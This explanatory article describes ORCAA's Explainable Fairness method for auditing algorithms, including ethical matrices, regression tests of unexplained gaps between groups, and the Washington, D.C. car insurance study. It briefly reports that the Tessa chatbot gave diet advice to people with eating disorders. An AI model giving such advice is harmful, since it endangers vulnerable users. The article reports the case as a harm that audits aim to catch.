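# Explainable Fairness: Cathy O'Neil and ORCAA's framework for testing algorithms

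## ORCAA's audits and the ethical matrix

Explainable Fairness is a procedure for deciding whether an algorithm treats groups of people fairly. Someone with authority picks a group that the law protects and a result that matters to people, such as an insurance premium or a job interview. They measure how far groups differ in that result and decide which explanations for the difference are acceptable. The American firm O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, or ORCAA, developed the procedure. *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024) describes it in a law review article.

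Cathy O'Neil is a mathematician with a doctorate from Harvard. She taught at Barnard College, then worked as an analyst at the hedge fund D.E. Shaw and as a data scientist at New York start-ups. Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) criticised scoring systems that are secret, unfair and used on large numbers of people. She founded ORCAA a month after it came out. Jacob Appel, who studied mathematics at Columbia, is the firm's chief strategist and, according to ORCAA, specialises in designing tests that show how an algorithm affects people.

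The idea for the firm came from an earlier case, which O'Neil described in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General had hired her to help pursue a payday lender that forced borrowers to buy sham insurance. She used the lender's data to calculate an effective annual interest rate above 500%, when state law allowed about 36%, and one graph persuaded the judge that the borrowers should get their money back. The graph had no further use after the case, and no rule required other lenders to report the same figure. O'Neil thought there should be such a rule.

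Lawmakers were starting to demand "unbiased" algorithms without defining the word. In its 2022 slide presentation *Explainable Fairness*, ORCAA pointed to new laws in New York City, Washington, D.C. and Colorado that left the key definitions to later rulemaking. Older anti-discrimination law offers no single definition either. An argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their likelihood of rearrest, shows what happens without one. As DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix* recounts, journalists at ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, answered that it measured fairness by "predictive parity", which roughly means that a given score should carry the same chance of rearrest in every group. More data would not have settled the argument, because the two sides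 were measuring fairness in different ways.

An algorithmic audit examines how an automated system could harm people and includes a plan for monitoring those harms. Fairness audits use some legal terms. A protected class is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on the basis of which anti-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. People who share one value of it, such as women, are a protected group. A proxy is a variable that partly stands in for a protected class because the two are correlated, as a home address can stand in for race in a segregated city. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

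There is no agreement on what an audit should include. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that one firm's seal of approval could mean far more scrutiny than another's. O'Neil told the reporters that she most often loses work because a client's lawyers fear finding a problem the company cannot fix. Illinois and Connecticut have since passed auditing laws that take effect in 2027, but in the Super Data Science Podcast interview O'Neil still complained of competitors who will write whatever a client wants to hear. She called for auditors to publish their methods and code.

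### Outcomes, not construction

ORCAA looks at what an algorithm does to people and largely sets aside how engineers built it. O'Neil described this approach at the 2022 annual meeting of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for property and casualty insurance actuaries. According to the society's account of the talk, she said she did not care how an algorithm was built or even what its inputs were: "I just care how it treats people."

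This has practical advantages. An auditor can put the same questions to a neural network, a flowchart or an office of clerks, and O'Neil describes her job as auditing bureaucracies. Trade secrecy also matters less. New York City's education department rated teachers with a model whose code neither O'Neil nor the department could inspect under the licence. After a journalist obtained and published the scores, a maths teacher noticed that the same teacher could score very differently from one class to another, which revealed a serious problem without access to the code. Auditors do need to know who belongs to which group. Companies often do not collect that information, and O'Neil (2023), in *Auditing as Policy*, warned that inferring it or surveying for it can be a separate project.

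O'Neil's deeper reason is her hypothesis that people who ask for an explanation have little interest in the mathematics and want to know why the outcomes are fair. Explainable AI, a field of research, instead tries to show how a model reaches its predictions. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, O'Neil (2023) argued that even the predictions of a simple linear regression are hard to explain, and that nobody can account for each word a large language model produces. She was equally critical of the technical literature on fairness, which has dozens of competing metrics. She would rather be able to say, for example, that average interest rates on student loans differed by less than one percentage point across racial groups after accounting for borrowers' credit scores.

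A regulator can use that sentence, but a rejected applicant may want to know why they were rejected, which a statement about averages will not explain. O'Neil acknowledges that a hiring system can be biased against women and still reject a particular woman for a valid reason, so bias that is plain in the data may be very hard to prove in her case. Other objections to judging algorithms by outcomes alone mostly concern what a passed test proves.

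An auditor can find problems without examining a model's internals, but fixing them requires working on those internals. When ORCAA audited the hiring software company HireVue in 2020, it did not examine the code or the training data, although HireVue told The Markup that it had not restricted access. Yet many of the safeguards listed in ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concern how the models are built. HireVue was balancing its training data, phasing out features taken from candidates' faces, and dropping variables that correlated strongly with race, gender or age but predicted little about the job.

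### The ethical matrix

Anyone who tests outcomes must first decide which outcomes matter, and to whom. ORCAA does this with the ethical matrix, a table that has a row for each group of stakeholders and a column for each concern.

The format comes from food ethics. Ben Mepham, of the Centre for Applied Bioethics at the University of Nottingham, introduced it in 1994 to help people with little training in ethics think about new farm technologies. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) uses three standard columns for wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. It treats these as *prima facie* principles, a notion taken from the medical ethicists Beauchamp and Childress. Each principle counts but can yield to a weightier one in a given case. For a hormone that raises milk yields, the rows are dairy farmers, consumers, cows and the wider living environment, and respect for a cow's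 autonomy means behavioural freedom. Users can score the cells from −2 to +2, but the manual warns strongly against adding up the scores, since the cells do not carry equal weight.

O'Neil and the philosopher Hanna Gunn applied the tool to algorithms in "Near-Term Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Matrix", a chapter in S. Matthew Liao's collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In a review of the collection, *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Symons (2025) read the chapter mainly as a case for a method that helps data scientists and ethicists understand how AI is designed. ORCAA's version differs visibly in its columns, which come from the stakeholders' own worries. Mepham's followers had already moved some way in that direction. A Norwegian matrix on fisheries, for example, replaced two of the three principles after talks with fishermen,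 consumers and others.

An ORCAA audit starts by defining a use case, which specifies who uses the system, on whom, and to make what decision. A risk score for type II diabetes raises different concerns when a doctor uses it than when an employer uses it as a pretext not to hire someone. Very broad systems have too many uses for this step to work. O'Neil accepts that nobody can audit ChatGPT or Facebook's newsfeed comprehensively, and proposes examining high-risk pairs of stakeholder and harm one at a time, such as teenagers and disordered eating. A narrow use case also limits the conclusions an audit can support. The HireVue audit covered one kind of assessment for early-career candidates, which ORCAA said was not necessarily representative of the company's business. HireVue nonetheless quoted the favourable finding in a press release, and critics accused it of using the audit as a publicity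 stunt.

The auditor then asks each group of stakeholders, in nontechnical terms, how the system could fail or benefit them. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in which ORCAA explains its methods, counts anyone the algorithm affects as a stakeholder, including its builders. Subgroups get separate rows where their concerns differ, as those of lighter- and darker-skinned people may with facial recognition. The stakeholders' answers become the columns. With a payment company's fraud detector, for example, a false alarm freezes an innocent customer's account, while a missed fraud costs the company money but doesn't concern most customers.

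In the last step, validation and ranking, the auditor estimates how likely each harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly it would hurt them, using existing data where possible. The auditor also checks for legal limits. A red cell in the matrix means that someone could suffer severe harm or that the system would breach a hard constraint. A yellow cell means a lesser concern, and a green cell means a satisfied aim.

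O'Neil's credit-scoring example, which she showed to the actuaries, builds on a study by Moritz Hardt and colleagues of a hypothetical lender. She chose three rows and four columns. If a "positive" is a prediction that the applicant will repay, the concerns work out roughly like this for each party:

| | Company profit | False positives | False negatives | Data quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Interest earned, less losses on bad loans | Loans that go unpaid | Good customers turned away | Worse predictions |
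| White customers | No direct stake | Debt they cannot repay | Refusal although they would have repaid | Errors in their credit reports |
| Black customers | No direct stake | Debt they cannot repay | The same refusal, perhaps more often | The same errors, and perhaps thinner records |

The two groups of customers have separate rows because the differences between them appear only when someone checks how often each thing happens. Hardt and colleagues had applied five standards of racial fairness to the lender and found that its profit fell as the standard grew stricter. O'Neil concluded that a lender in a competitive market has little reason to adopt a costly standard alone, so a society that wants one has to impose it on every lender at once.

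The matrix does not provide a way to choose between standards. In *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, Schroeder and Palmer made the same complaint about Mepham's original, which they judged helpful for finding facts but much less so for weighing the ethical problems it uncovered. The colours help a little, since somebody has to declare which problems are urgent, but they don't settle who decides. O'Neil has said that the matrix must serve people who have no part in the discussion. At HireVue, ORCAA interviewed outside groups that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates, but then discussed the ranking of concerns with HireVue, the client.

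### Mapping, measuring and managing risk

In her Senate statement, O'Neil explained how ORCAA's tools fit the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST asks organisations to map, measure and manage the risks of each AI system, with governance applying to all three steps. The ethical matrix is used to map the risks. Explainable Fairness measures one kind of risk, that a system works less well for some groups than for others, and O'Neil added that there are other risks to worry about.

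To manage the risks of an algorithm in use, O'Neil proposes a "cockpit" of monitored measurements, each with a limit. Engineers test a plane before it leaves the factory, but it still needs instruments in flight. Suppose a hiring algorithm scores candidates, sorts them into three tiers, and leaves managers to pick whom to interview. An auditor worried about gender bias could track the average score of women and men, their shares in each tier, or the proportion invited to interview, and might well want to track all three. O'Neil distrusts single numbers because, when she worked in finance, she saw banks game a standard measure of risk by moving the danger into the part of the distribution that it didn't cover.

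A settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements is close to a working cockpit. According to *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a slide deck for a California Assembly committee, the dials compare the people eligible to see an advertisement with the people who saw it, by race and gender. The targets tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks them.

Much of what a matrix turns up never reaches a test of the gap, meaning the difference between groups in the average outcome. Some harms involve no comparison between groups at all. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot, Tessa, that had been giving diet advice to its visitors. In a matrix that ORCAA sketched afterwards, one red cell was toxic advice to people with eating disorders, which would be just as grave if the bot gave it evenly to every race and sex. (ORCAA drew this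 up with the failure already known, so it is no proof that a matrix would have caught it.)

Groups with equal average outcomes can also have different error rates. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, 60 of whom would repay, and a lender approves 60 from each group, so the gap in approvals is zero. If 55 of those approved in the first group would repay but only 45 in the second, the lender has refused 5 creditworthy people in the first group and 15 in the second. A gap test would detect this only if it compared wrongful refusals, and a lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

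Stakeholders in the HireVue audit worried about candidates who could not or would not take the assessment, a concern that remains even if the scores are perfectly fair to everyone who does. HireVue looked at its records and found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to give up partway through, but it had no data on candidates who dropped out before starting.

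## How the framework defines and tests fairness

Under Explainable Fairness, no ethnic, gender or age group should fare better than another on average unless there is a valid explanation, according to ORCAA's 2022 slides. The regulator decides which explanations are valid. A characteristic that it accepts as explaining part of a gap between groups is a legitimate factor, and the gap that remains after accounting for all legitimate factors is the unexplained gap. The regulator compares this with a threshold, which is the largest unexplained gap it will accept.

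### The loop

ORCAA has presented the procedure as three steps, as five steps and as a loop. The loop is the easiest to follow. Nibbelin (2026), in *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing*, reports how O'Neil explained it to an audience of actuaries:

1. Setup: name the outcome of interest, such as an insurance premium, and the protected class, such as sex.
2. Measure: calculate the gap between the groups.
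3. Evaluate: the regulator looks at the gap. If the gap is acceptable, the system is fair and the test ends.
4. Negotiate: if it is not, the company may propose a factor that explains it. If the regulator accepts the factor, everyone goes back to step 2 and measures again with that factor accounted for. If the company has no acceptable explanation left and the gap is still too large, the system is unfair.

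The different versions of the framework all describe the same procedure. The three-step version on ORCAA's website has separate steps for choosing the class and choosing the outcome, and puts everything else into a "measure and explain loop". The five steps in the 2022 slides include inferring each person's race or gender when the company has no record of it, which the loop assumes has already been done. The slides have no separate step for judging the size of the gap, though one has a note about what "significant" means. The flowchart that O'Neil showed the actuaries comes from the 2024 law review article and mainly adds two explicit endpoints, fair and unfair. *Algorithm Audits* acknowledges in a note beside the same chart that defining a "big" difference would need its own flowchart.

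Each run of the test covers one protected class and one outcome, so a real audit needs several runs. In the website's hiring example, the outcome could be getting a job offer, being invited to interview, passing the résumé screen, or even applying. An employer that passes the test for interviews could still fail it for job offers.

When an actuary asked in 2023 what to do about a large remaining gap, O'Neil said an insurer can "decorrelate" its results from race, much as a hedge fund adjusts its portfolio so that its returns stop following the stock market.

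### Who decides, and for whom

Under the framework, the regulator sets the threshold and rules on each proposed factor, the company argues for its factors, and data scientists do the measuring. O'Neil has insisted that technical people stay out of the regulator's role. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Bias, Risk and Regulation* (2023) describes the 2023 meeting where someone asked how actuaries should tell good discrimination from bad. "It's a question for regulators," she said. She did not consider it a technical question, though the answer would affect the mathematics.

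Regulators are therefore the main intended users, and some have hired the firm. According to State of Reform, Colorado's Division of Insurance contracted with ORCAA to help implement the state's law on big data in insurance. The slides also promote ORCAA's testing software, Pilot, as a way to show a regulator which companies are the "stragglers", so the firm has a commercial interest in regulators adopting the approach. A company can go through the loop without a regulator, but then it decides for itself whether its excuses are acceptable.

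Besides competition between lenders, O'Neil had an earlier reason for wanting one rule for a whole market. In 2015, years before the framework existed, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, was pursuing racial discrimination in car loans. O'Neil discussed the statistics in *Nerdy comments about measuring disparate impact* (2015), a post on her blog, mathbabe. If a dealer has two locations and only one treats minority borrowers badly, pooling the loans makes the bad location look better than it is and the good one worse. Splitting them may leave too few loans at each location to prove anything. Either choice is defensible, so a bank will always argue for whichever model costs it least. O'Neil called this "gaming between models" and proposed a common standard to stop it. She admitted that companies might game the standard too, but guessed they would do so less. When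 a reader suggested picking a model at random in each case, she replied that the standard could also require passing all of them.

### The regression

The measuring step usually takes the form of a linear regression, a method that finds the straight-line relationship that best fits a set of data. With one legitimate factor it looks like this:

outcome = c + b₁ × group + b₂ × factor + error

Here *group* is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, *c* is a constant, and *error* is whatever the other terms don't capture. The coefficient b₂ is the change in the outcome for each extra unit of the factor. b₁ is the unexplained gap, meaning the average difference in outcome between people in different groups who have the same value of the factor. Without the factor term, b₁ is the raw gap.

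The following example uses invented figures for a student lender. APR (annual percentage rate) is the yearly cost of a loan, and FICO is a widely used American credit score.

| | White borrowers | Black borrowers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average APR | 7.0% | 9.2% | 2.2 percentage points |
| Average FICO score | 730 | 690 | 40 FICO points |

The raw gap of 2.2 percentage points exceeds the regulator's threshold of one. The lender proposes FICO scores as an explanation, and the regulator accepts them. The data scientists run the regression and find that each extra FICO point is associated with an APR 0.04 percentage points lower. The 40-point difference in scores therefore accounts for 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 percentage points, which leaves b₁ at 0.6. The regulator can now make the kind of statement O'Neil offered the Senate: the lender's rates were fair, in the sense that average APR differed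 by less than one percentage point between Black and white borrowers after accounting for FICO scores.

With a threshold of half a point, the lender would have had to propose another factor, perhaps the borrower's major, since some degrees lead to better-paid jobs. O'Neil has questioned whether lenders should charge students more for their field of study, especially when colleges may have steered them into it to improve graduation rates.

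ORCAA's slides also let a company stop if b₁ is "non statistically significant", meaning that chance could plausibly have produced a gap of that size. This is a weak reason to declare a system fair, because even a large gap is not significant when there are few enough records. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, also found that the usual standard errors can be wrong. They assume some randomness in the outcome, but a pricing algorithm normally returns the same price every time for the same customer. For car insurance quotes in Illinois, the corrected standard errors ranged from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the usual ones, depending on the company.

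Huang and Hooker would pass a company only if the whole range of plausible values for the gap falls within the regulator's tolerance. All 34 Illinois insurers failed this test. Annual premiums were $34 to $158 higher in zip codes with mostly minority residents than in white ones, after accounting for the area's risk and whether it was in Chicago. The data covered quotes for only one type of driver and compared neighbourhoods rather than people, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence against any insurer.

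### An older idea, and the choice of factors

Huang and Hooker use the same regression to test conditional demographic parity, which requires groups to have the same outcomes once legitimate factors are held equal. The strict version requires the full distribution of outcomes to match, but the regression compares only averages. A lender could overcharge Black borrowers with low scores, undercharge those with high scores, and still have a b₁ near zero.

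The criterion is older than ORCAA's framework. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) traces it to a 2013 paper by Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders, whose title distinguishes "explainable discrimination" from "illegal discrimination". What counts as explainable depends on which factors are permitted. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) points out that if no factors are permitted, average premiums must be equal for every group, while if every variable is permitted, the insurer only has to avoid using the protected class itself. A regulator can therefore make the test nearly impossible to pass or nearly impossible to fail just by choosing the factors. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warned that decision makers could use the criterion to game the system, and recommended leaving the choice of factors to domain experts or law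 officers. ORCAA mostly contributes a procedure for making that choice.

O'Neil illustrates the problem with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when the university admitted men at a higher rate than women. When researchers looked at individual departments, they found that women had tended to apply to the more competitive ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within the subgroups.

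Suppose a university has two departments that treat men and women identically. The first admits 60% of its applicants and the second admits 20%. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. If department is a legitimate factor, the 24-point gap disappears, because men and women are then compared within each department, where their admission rates are equal.

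O'Neil told the actuaries that both findings are true, depending on the context. Accounting for department makes sense if the complaint is that admissions committees mark women down, but it removes the disparity in dispute if the complaint is that the university provides too few places in the subjects women choose. The data are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which complaint the test is about.

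### The balancing test

The 2022 slides propose a way to discipline that decision, using car insurance as the example. The outcome is the loss ratio, which is the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it collects. A premium consists of losses, expenses and profit, so

loss ratio = 1 − (expenses ÷ premium) − (profit ÷ premium)

A group with a low loss ratio gets less back in claims for each dollar it pays in premiums. ORCAA reasoned that expenses might legitimately take a larger share of one group's premiums, though insurers would have to justify the difference, but that profit "probably can't."

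A regulator that chooses the loss ratio in effect accepts differences in claims as legitimate before any negotiation begins, without anyone having to argue for them. If one group pays twice the premium and makes twice the claims, its loss ratio is the same as everyone else's and the test finds no disparity. By 2023 O'Neil was recommending that tests also cover outcomes that consumers notice.

If there is a gap in loss ratios, the insurer can propose factors to explain it, and most of them must pass a balancing test. The test uses r², the share of the variation in one variable that a regression on another accounts for. The r² for predicting the loss ratio from the factor, divided by the r² for predicting the factor from race, must be at least *x*. The second r² must also be no more than *y*, and all the accepted factors together must not predict race beyond a limit *z*. ORCAA left *x*, *y*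 and *z* blank.

Here are two candidate factors with invented values:

| Proposed factor | r², factor predicting loss ratio | r², race predicting factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual mileage | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.6 |
| Credit-based insurance score | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.1 |

With *x* at 0.25 and *y* at 0.05, mileage passes. The credit score fails because it is a much stronger proxy for race, although it predicts the loss ratio slightly better. If *x* were 0.05, both would pass. The third limit matters when several weak proxies add up. Two uncorrelated factors that each have an r² of 0.04 with race would together predict race with an r² of 0.08.

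The values in the first column are tiny because most drivers make no claim in a given year. Individual loss ratios are therefore mostly zero, with a few very large exceptions, and no factor predicts them well. Averaging each driver's claims over several years would raise the values without making the use of any factor better justified. A regulator would have to specify the form of the data for a value of *x* to be meaningful.

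Oddly, a factor does worst on this part of the test when the insurer has priced it correctly. Suppose drivers with low credit scores cost an insurer $1,200 a year in claims and drivers with high scores cost $600. An insurer that prices this difference exactly might charge them $2,000 and $1,000. Both groups then have a loss ratio of 60%, so the credit score does not predict the loss ratio and fails the balancing test. If the insurer ignored credit scores and charged everyone $1,500, the loss ratios would be 80% and 40%, and the score would predict them very well.

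This does little harm when the outcome is the loss ratio. A factor unrelated to the loss ratio cannot shrink a gap in loss ratios, so the insurer loses nothing when the regulator rejects it. But if a regulator used the same test to decide which factors may explain a gap in premiums, it would reject accurately priced factors whether or not they were strong proxies for race. It should instead measure how well each factor predicts claims. The case is realistic. Huang (2026) reports in *When algorithms set your premium* that Philip Barlow of the D.C. insurance department said his office had wanted to ban credit scores but became more conflicted after insurers' claims data turned out to align with their premiums.

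Jacob Appel raised another difficulty in a margin note on the slides. Some costs of a policy are fixed, such as a minimum commission for the agent or the fee for looking up a car's repair history. A fixed cost of $100 is 20% of a $500 premium but 5% of a $2,000 one, so owners of cheap cars will tend to have lower loss ratios even if the insurer earns the same profit margin on everyone. Appel thought regulators would have to allow factors like car value "even if they are highly correlated with race". That would override the limit *y*. He suggested admitting any variable with a clear causal link to the expense ratio, then added, "But we need to figure this out." The next slide starts from the assumption that car value has been accepted.

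### When accounting for a factor hides discrimination

The main objection to this kind of test is that a company can explain away a gap with a factor that is part of the problem. Ian Ayres, an economist and lawyer at Yale, calls this included-variable bias. In *Brief of Ian Ayres as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent* (2014), submitted to the US Supreme Court in a housing case, he contrasts it with the more familiar omitted-variable bias. Someone trying to prove intentional discrimination worries about leaving out a factor that drove the decision. In a disparate impact case, where intent does not matter, a primary worry is including a factor that the business had no good reason to use.

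Ayres's example is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the company required a high school diploma for certain jobs. The requirement disproportionately excluded Black applicants and was not a reasonable measure of how well people did the work. Controlling for diplomas in a regression would shrink the racial gap in hiring, but only because the diploma rule was causing it. Ayres argues that this shrinkage helps the plaintiffs because it measures the damage done by the unlawful rule.

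The same thing could happen with the invented student lender. Suppose the lender also accounts for the rank of each borrower's college, one of the factors in ORCAA's slides, and the unexplained gap falls from 0.6 to 0.1 percentage points. The lender looks fairer if college rank has a sound business justification. Otherwise, the 0.5-point drop measures how much the lender's use of college rank disadvantages Black borrowers.

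The effect also appears in real data. In *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), Jung and colleagues examined 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that traditional tests can substantially underestimate disparities. Their alternative uses all the available information to estimate the risk that a decision is meant to address, then accounts for that estimate alone, so a factor counts only as far as it helps to predict the risk. The method needs a clearly measurable objective, and a bad measure can itself be discriminatory. One health insurer, discussed at the 2023 actuaries' meeting, chose patients for extra help by predicting their future costs. Black patients had received less treatment and so cost less, which made the algorithm less likely to pick them. Jung and colleagues therefore also check how much mismeasured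 risk could change the result.

ORCAA's framework addresses Ayres's concern by requiring the company to justify each factor in the context where it is used. O'Neil thinks a FICO score may be legitimate in lending but is probably inappropriate for disability claims, where age and type of injury have more to do with recovery time. She has also noticed that judges and regulators prefer factors that people can control or that relate directly to risk. Because the procedure adds factors one at a time, a regulator can see how much of the gap each one removes, so a diploma rule that removed most of a hiring gap would at least be easy to notice.

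The framework makes it hard for a company to slip in a factor unnoticed. It is weaker when the regulator is easily persuaded or short of staff, because it lets the parties argue over a factor but gives no rule for deciding whether to accept it. The balancing test was meant to be such a rule, but the framework leaves its limits unspecified.

Even a well-chosen factor can explain too much of a gap, because the regression doesn't test whether the company charges a justified amount for it. The student lender charged Black borrowers an extra 1.6 percentage points on average for having lower FICO scores, and the test treated all of it as explained. If the higher risk of default justified only 1.0 percentage points, the unexplained gap would be 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.6, and the lender would fail. To discover this, the regulator would have to compare the lender's prices with its records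 of defaults, which the loop doesn't require.

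## The test on car insurance in Washington, D.C.

The insurance regulator in Washington, D.C. compared prices with losses when it applied the framework to car insurance. Black drivers paid far more than white drivers on average, but they cost insurers more by an even larger factor. The market therefore looked unfair to Black drivers on price, but favourable to them on price relative to losses.

In 2020, staff at the district's insurance regulator, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), began looking into insurers' use of credit scores, education, occupation, home ownership and marital status, and found that the data they needed was not generally available. An earlier examination had concluded that insurers' pricing models worked as intended, but could not determine whether the models were unintentionally biased. DISB hired ORCAA in 2022, consulted insurers and consumer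 groups, and published the final version of its *Report on Market Conduct Examination* in November 2024.

### The design

DISB required every company selling private car insurance in the District to submit data. The study covers policies from 2019 to 2021. ORCAA concentrated on policies with one driver and one vehicle, which made up 64% of all policies and 54% of premiums. DISB did not ask for details of the pricing models, in line with ORCAA's focus on outcomes. Nobody audited the insurers' data for accuracy.

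DISB's actuaries had already approved all of these prices as not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The department wanted to know whether premiums could be inequitable across the whole market even though each company had followed an approved plan.

DISB wrote its definition of fairness as a sentence with blanks to fill in. Premiums are "racially equitable" if the averages for different race groups are close enough once the analyst has accounted for "allowed factors", DISB's term for legitimate factors. A linear regression measured the difference. DISB did not set a threshold for "close enough" because it wanted a baseline measurement first. It suggested that a later threshold might single out insurers whose gap is above the market median, or might tighten every year.

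DISB would allow a factor that meets any of three conditions. The first is a "rational explanation" of how the factor contributes to losses, which must be plausible and understandable to a layperson but need not strictly prove causation. The second is that nobody expects the factor to correlate strongly with race, as is the case with gender. The third is passing a balancing test, but DISB left the design of that test for later, so no factor in the study had to pass one.

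DISB's choice of factors was not entirely consistent. It named marital status as a possible proxy for race when explaining why it was doing the study, but then accounted for it as an allowed factor. The Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024) put the share of married people at 51% for white Americans and 29% for Black Americans. The unexplained gap would probably have been larger if DISB had not accounted for marital status.

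### Guessing each driver's race

Insurers do not record race, so ORCAA inferred it with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method starts from census figures on the racial make-up of people who share a person's surname. It then adjusts for how common the person's first name is in each racial group and how likely members of each group are to live in the person's census block.

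Suppose, for simplicity, that half the people with a driver's surname are Black and the other half are white. If a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live on the driver's block, the odds that the driver is Black become 3 to 1. If the driver's first name is twice as common among white people, the odds drop to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is at best roughly true.

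The real calculation gives each driver a probability for each of seven census categories. ORCAA then assigned each driver the most likely category, so the driver in the example would count as Black, just like someone with a 99% probability of being Black. The probabilities can be right on average even when individual guesses are wrong, but the labels discard the probabilities. Four in ten drivers like this one would be white people counted as Black.

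Such mistakes can shrink or inflate the measured gap. Suppose 100 Black drivers pay $1,000 on average, 100 white drivers pay $700, and the method mislabels 20 in each group as the other race. If the mislabelled drivers pay the same as the rest of their group, the measured gap is $180 instead of $300. But a method that uses addresses will tend to mislabel Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods and white people in mostly Black ones, and these people may not be typical of their group. Suppose the mislabelled Black drivers pay $800 and the others $1,050, while the mislabelled white drivers pay $900 and the others $650. The true averages are still $1,000 and $700, but the measured gap is now $340. A common alternative is to weight each driver by the probability of being each race instead of assigning a label. If each driver had an 80% probability for the race the method assigned and 20% for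 the other, the measured gap would be $204, below the true $300.

D.C. doesn't let insurers price by territory, which makes an inflated result less likely there, but one is still possible because neighbourhoods differ in wealth and credit. To find out whether its figures are too high or too low, DISB would need to know how a sample of drivers describe their own race.

### The premium gap

White drivers paid an average of $705 a year, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers $722, Hispanic drivers $849, and Black drivers $1,031, which was $326 more than white drivers.

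ORCAA ran a series of regressions, starting with race alone and adding allowed factors one at a time. The first four factors, including the driver's age, driving record and the age of the car, reduced the gap to $295. Adding the rest, including marital status, coverage limits and any earlier lapse in insurance, reduced it to $271. Together, the factors explained only about a sixth of the gap. ORCAA repeated the analysis with the logarithm of the premium, which better suits insurers' frequent practice of multiplying a base rate by a series of factors, and got substantially the same results.

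Driving record explained some of the gap because Black drivers had more at-fault accidents on their records. The age of the car explained little, since Black and white drivers had cars of similar ages. The gap was widest for people with a drunk-driving offence on their record and disappeared among older drivers.

Price quotes showed the same racial pattern as premiums. Quotes from agents were lower than those from other channels, such as websites, and had a smaller racial gap, but Black consumers were less likely to get a quote from an agent. Some of the people DISB consulted thought agents might be finding discounts for their customers, but the data could not confirm this.

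### Credit scores and home ownership

DISB had no data on several factors that could explain much of the remaining $271. It had not collected car values, which Jacob Appel had expected regulators to allow. The missing data also included credit-based insurance scores, which insurers derive from a person's credit history to predict claims, and discounts for homeowners or for customers who buy several kinds of policy. Because insurers tend to multiply these factors together, several small disadvantages can combine into a large one.

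The Consumer Federation of America reported that in 2020, D.C. drivers with clean records paid an average of $557 if they had excellent credit and $1,306 if they had poor credit. It also reported that 21.3% of Black people and 5.4% of white people had credit scores below 620. If "poor credit" meant a score below 620, multiplying that difference of about 16 percentage points by the $749 difference in price would give roughly $119. This estimate is crude, partly because the racial figures are not specific to D.C., but it suggests that credit could account for a substantial part of the unexplained gap.

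DISB thought there was arguably no rational explanation why credit or home ownership predicts accidents. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), an insurers' trade group, had told a 2023 congressional hearing about studies linking credit scores to hard braking and acceleration. DISB replied that it would accept hard braking itself as a legitimate factor, but that an insurer using a proxy for it should have to consider a balancing test.

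The *R Sheet* (2021) from R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, makes the industry's case more broadly. It cites a 2007 study in which the scores helped insurers evaluate risk more accurately, and concludes that research does not seem to find discrimination in them. DISB cited a 2007 report by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, which found that Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented among those with low scores. Both findings can be true, since a score can predict claims and also act as a proxy for race. None of the insurers indicated to DISB that they had checked their factors for a correlation with race before using them.

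### The effect of past claims

Past claims are an obvious reason for a higher premium, but DISB had to analyse them separately. It had claims data only for the same three years as the premiums, and it could not track drivers who changed insurers. About 85% of drivers had no claims, and the rest had claims that varied enormously in size.

ORCAA matched 84,565 pairs of consecutive policy periods and used each driver's premium and claims in one period to predict the premium in the next. Each claim added about $30 to the next premium, nearly the same for Black and white drivers. Black drivers averaged more than twice as many claims as white drivers, but more than 80% of drivers in every group had none. Even an extra claim for every Black driver would explain only about $30 of the premium gap. DISB concluded that claims could not explain much of the gap.

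This evidence against claims as an explanation is weaker than it looks. The $30 is the increase from one policy period to the next, and the earlier premium already reflected older claims. DISB acknowledged that it would need a longer history to rule out claims. Insurers also charge for the claims they expect, so drivers in a category with high losses pay more even if they have never made a claim.

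ORCAA added race to the regression and found that Black drivers paid $35 more than white drivers with the same previous premium and number of claims. DISB called this a "Black penalty", but most of it could reflect the existing gap in premiums rather than a new surcharge at each renewal. In this regression, each dollar of the previous premium adds only about 91 cents to the next one, so a gap that stayed at $326 would produce a "penalty" of about $30.

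### Premium or loss ratio

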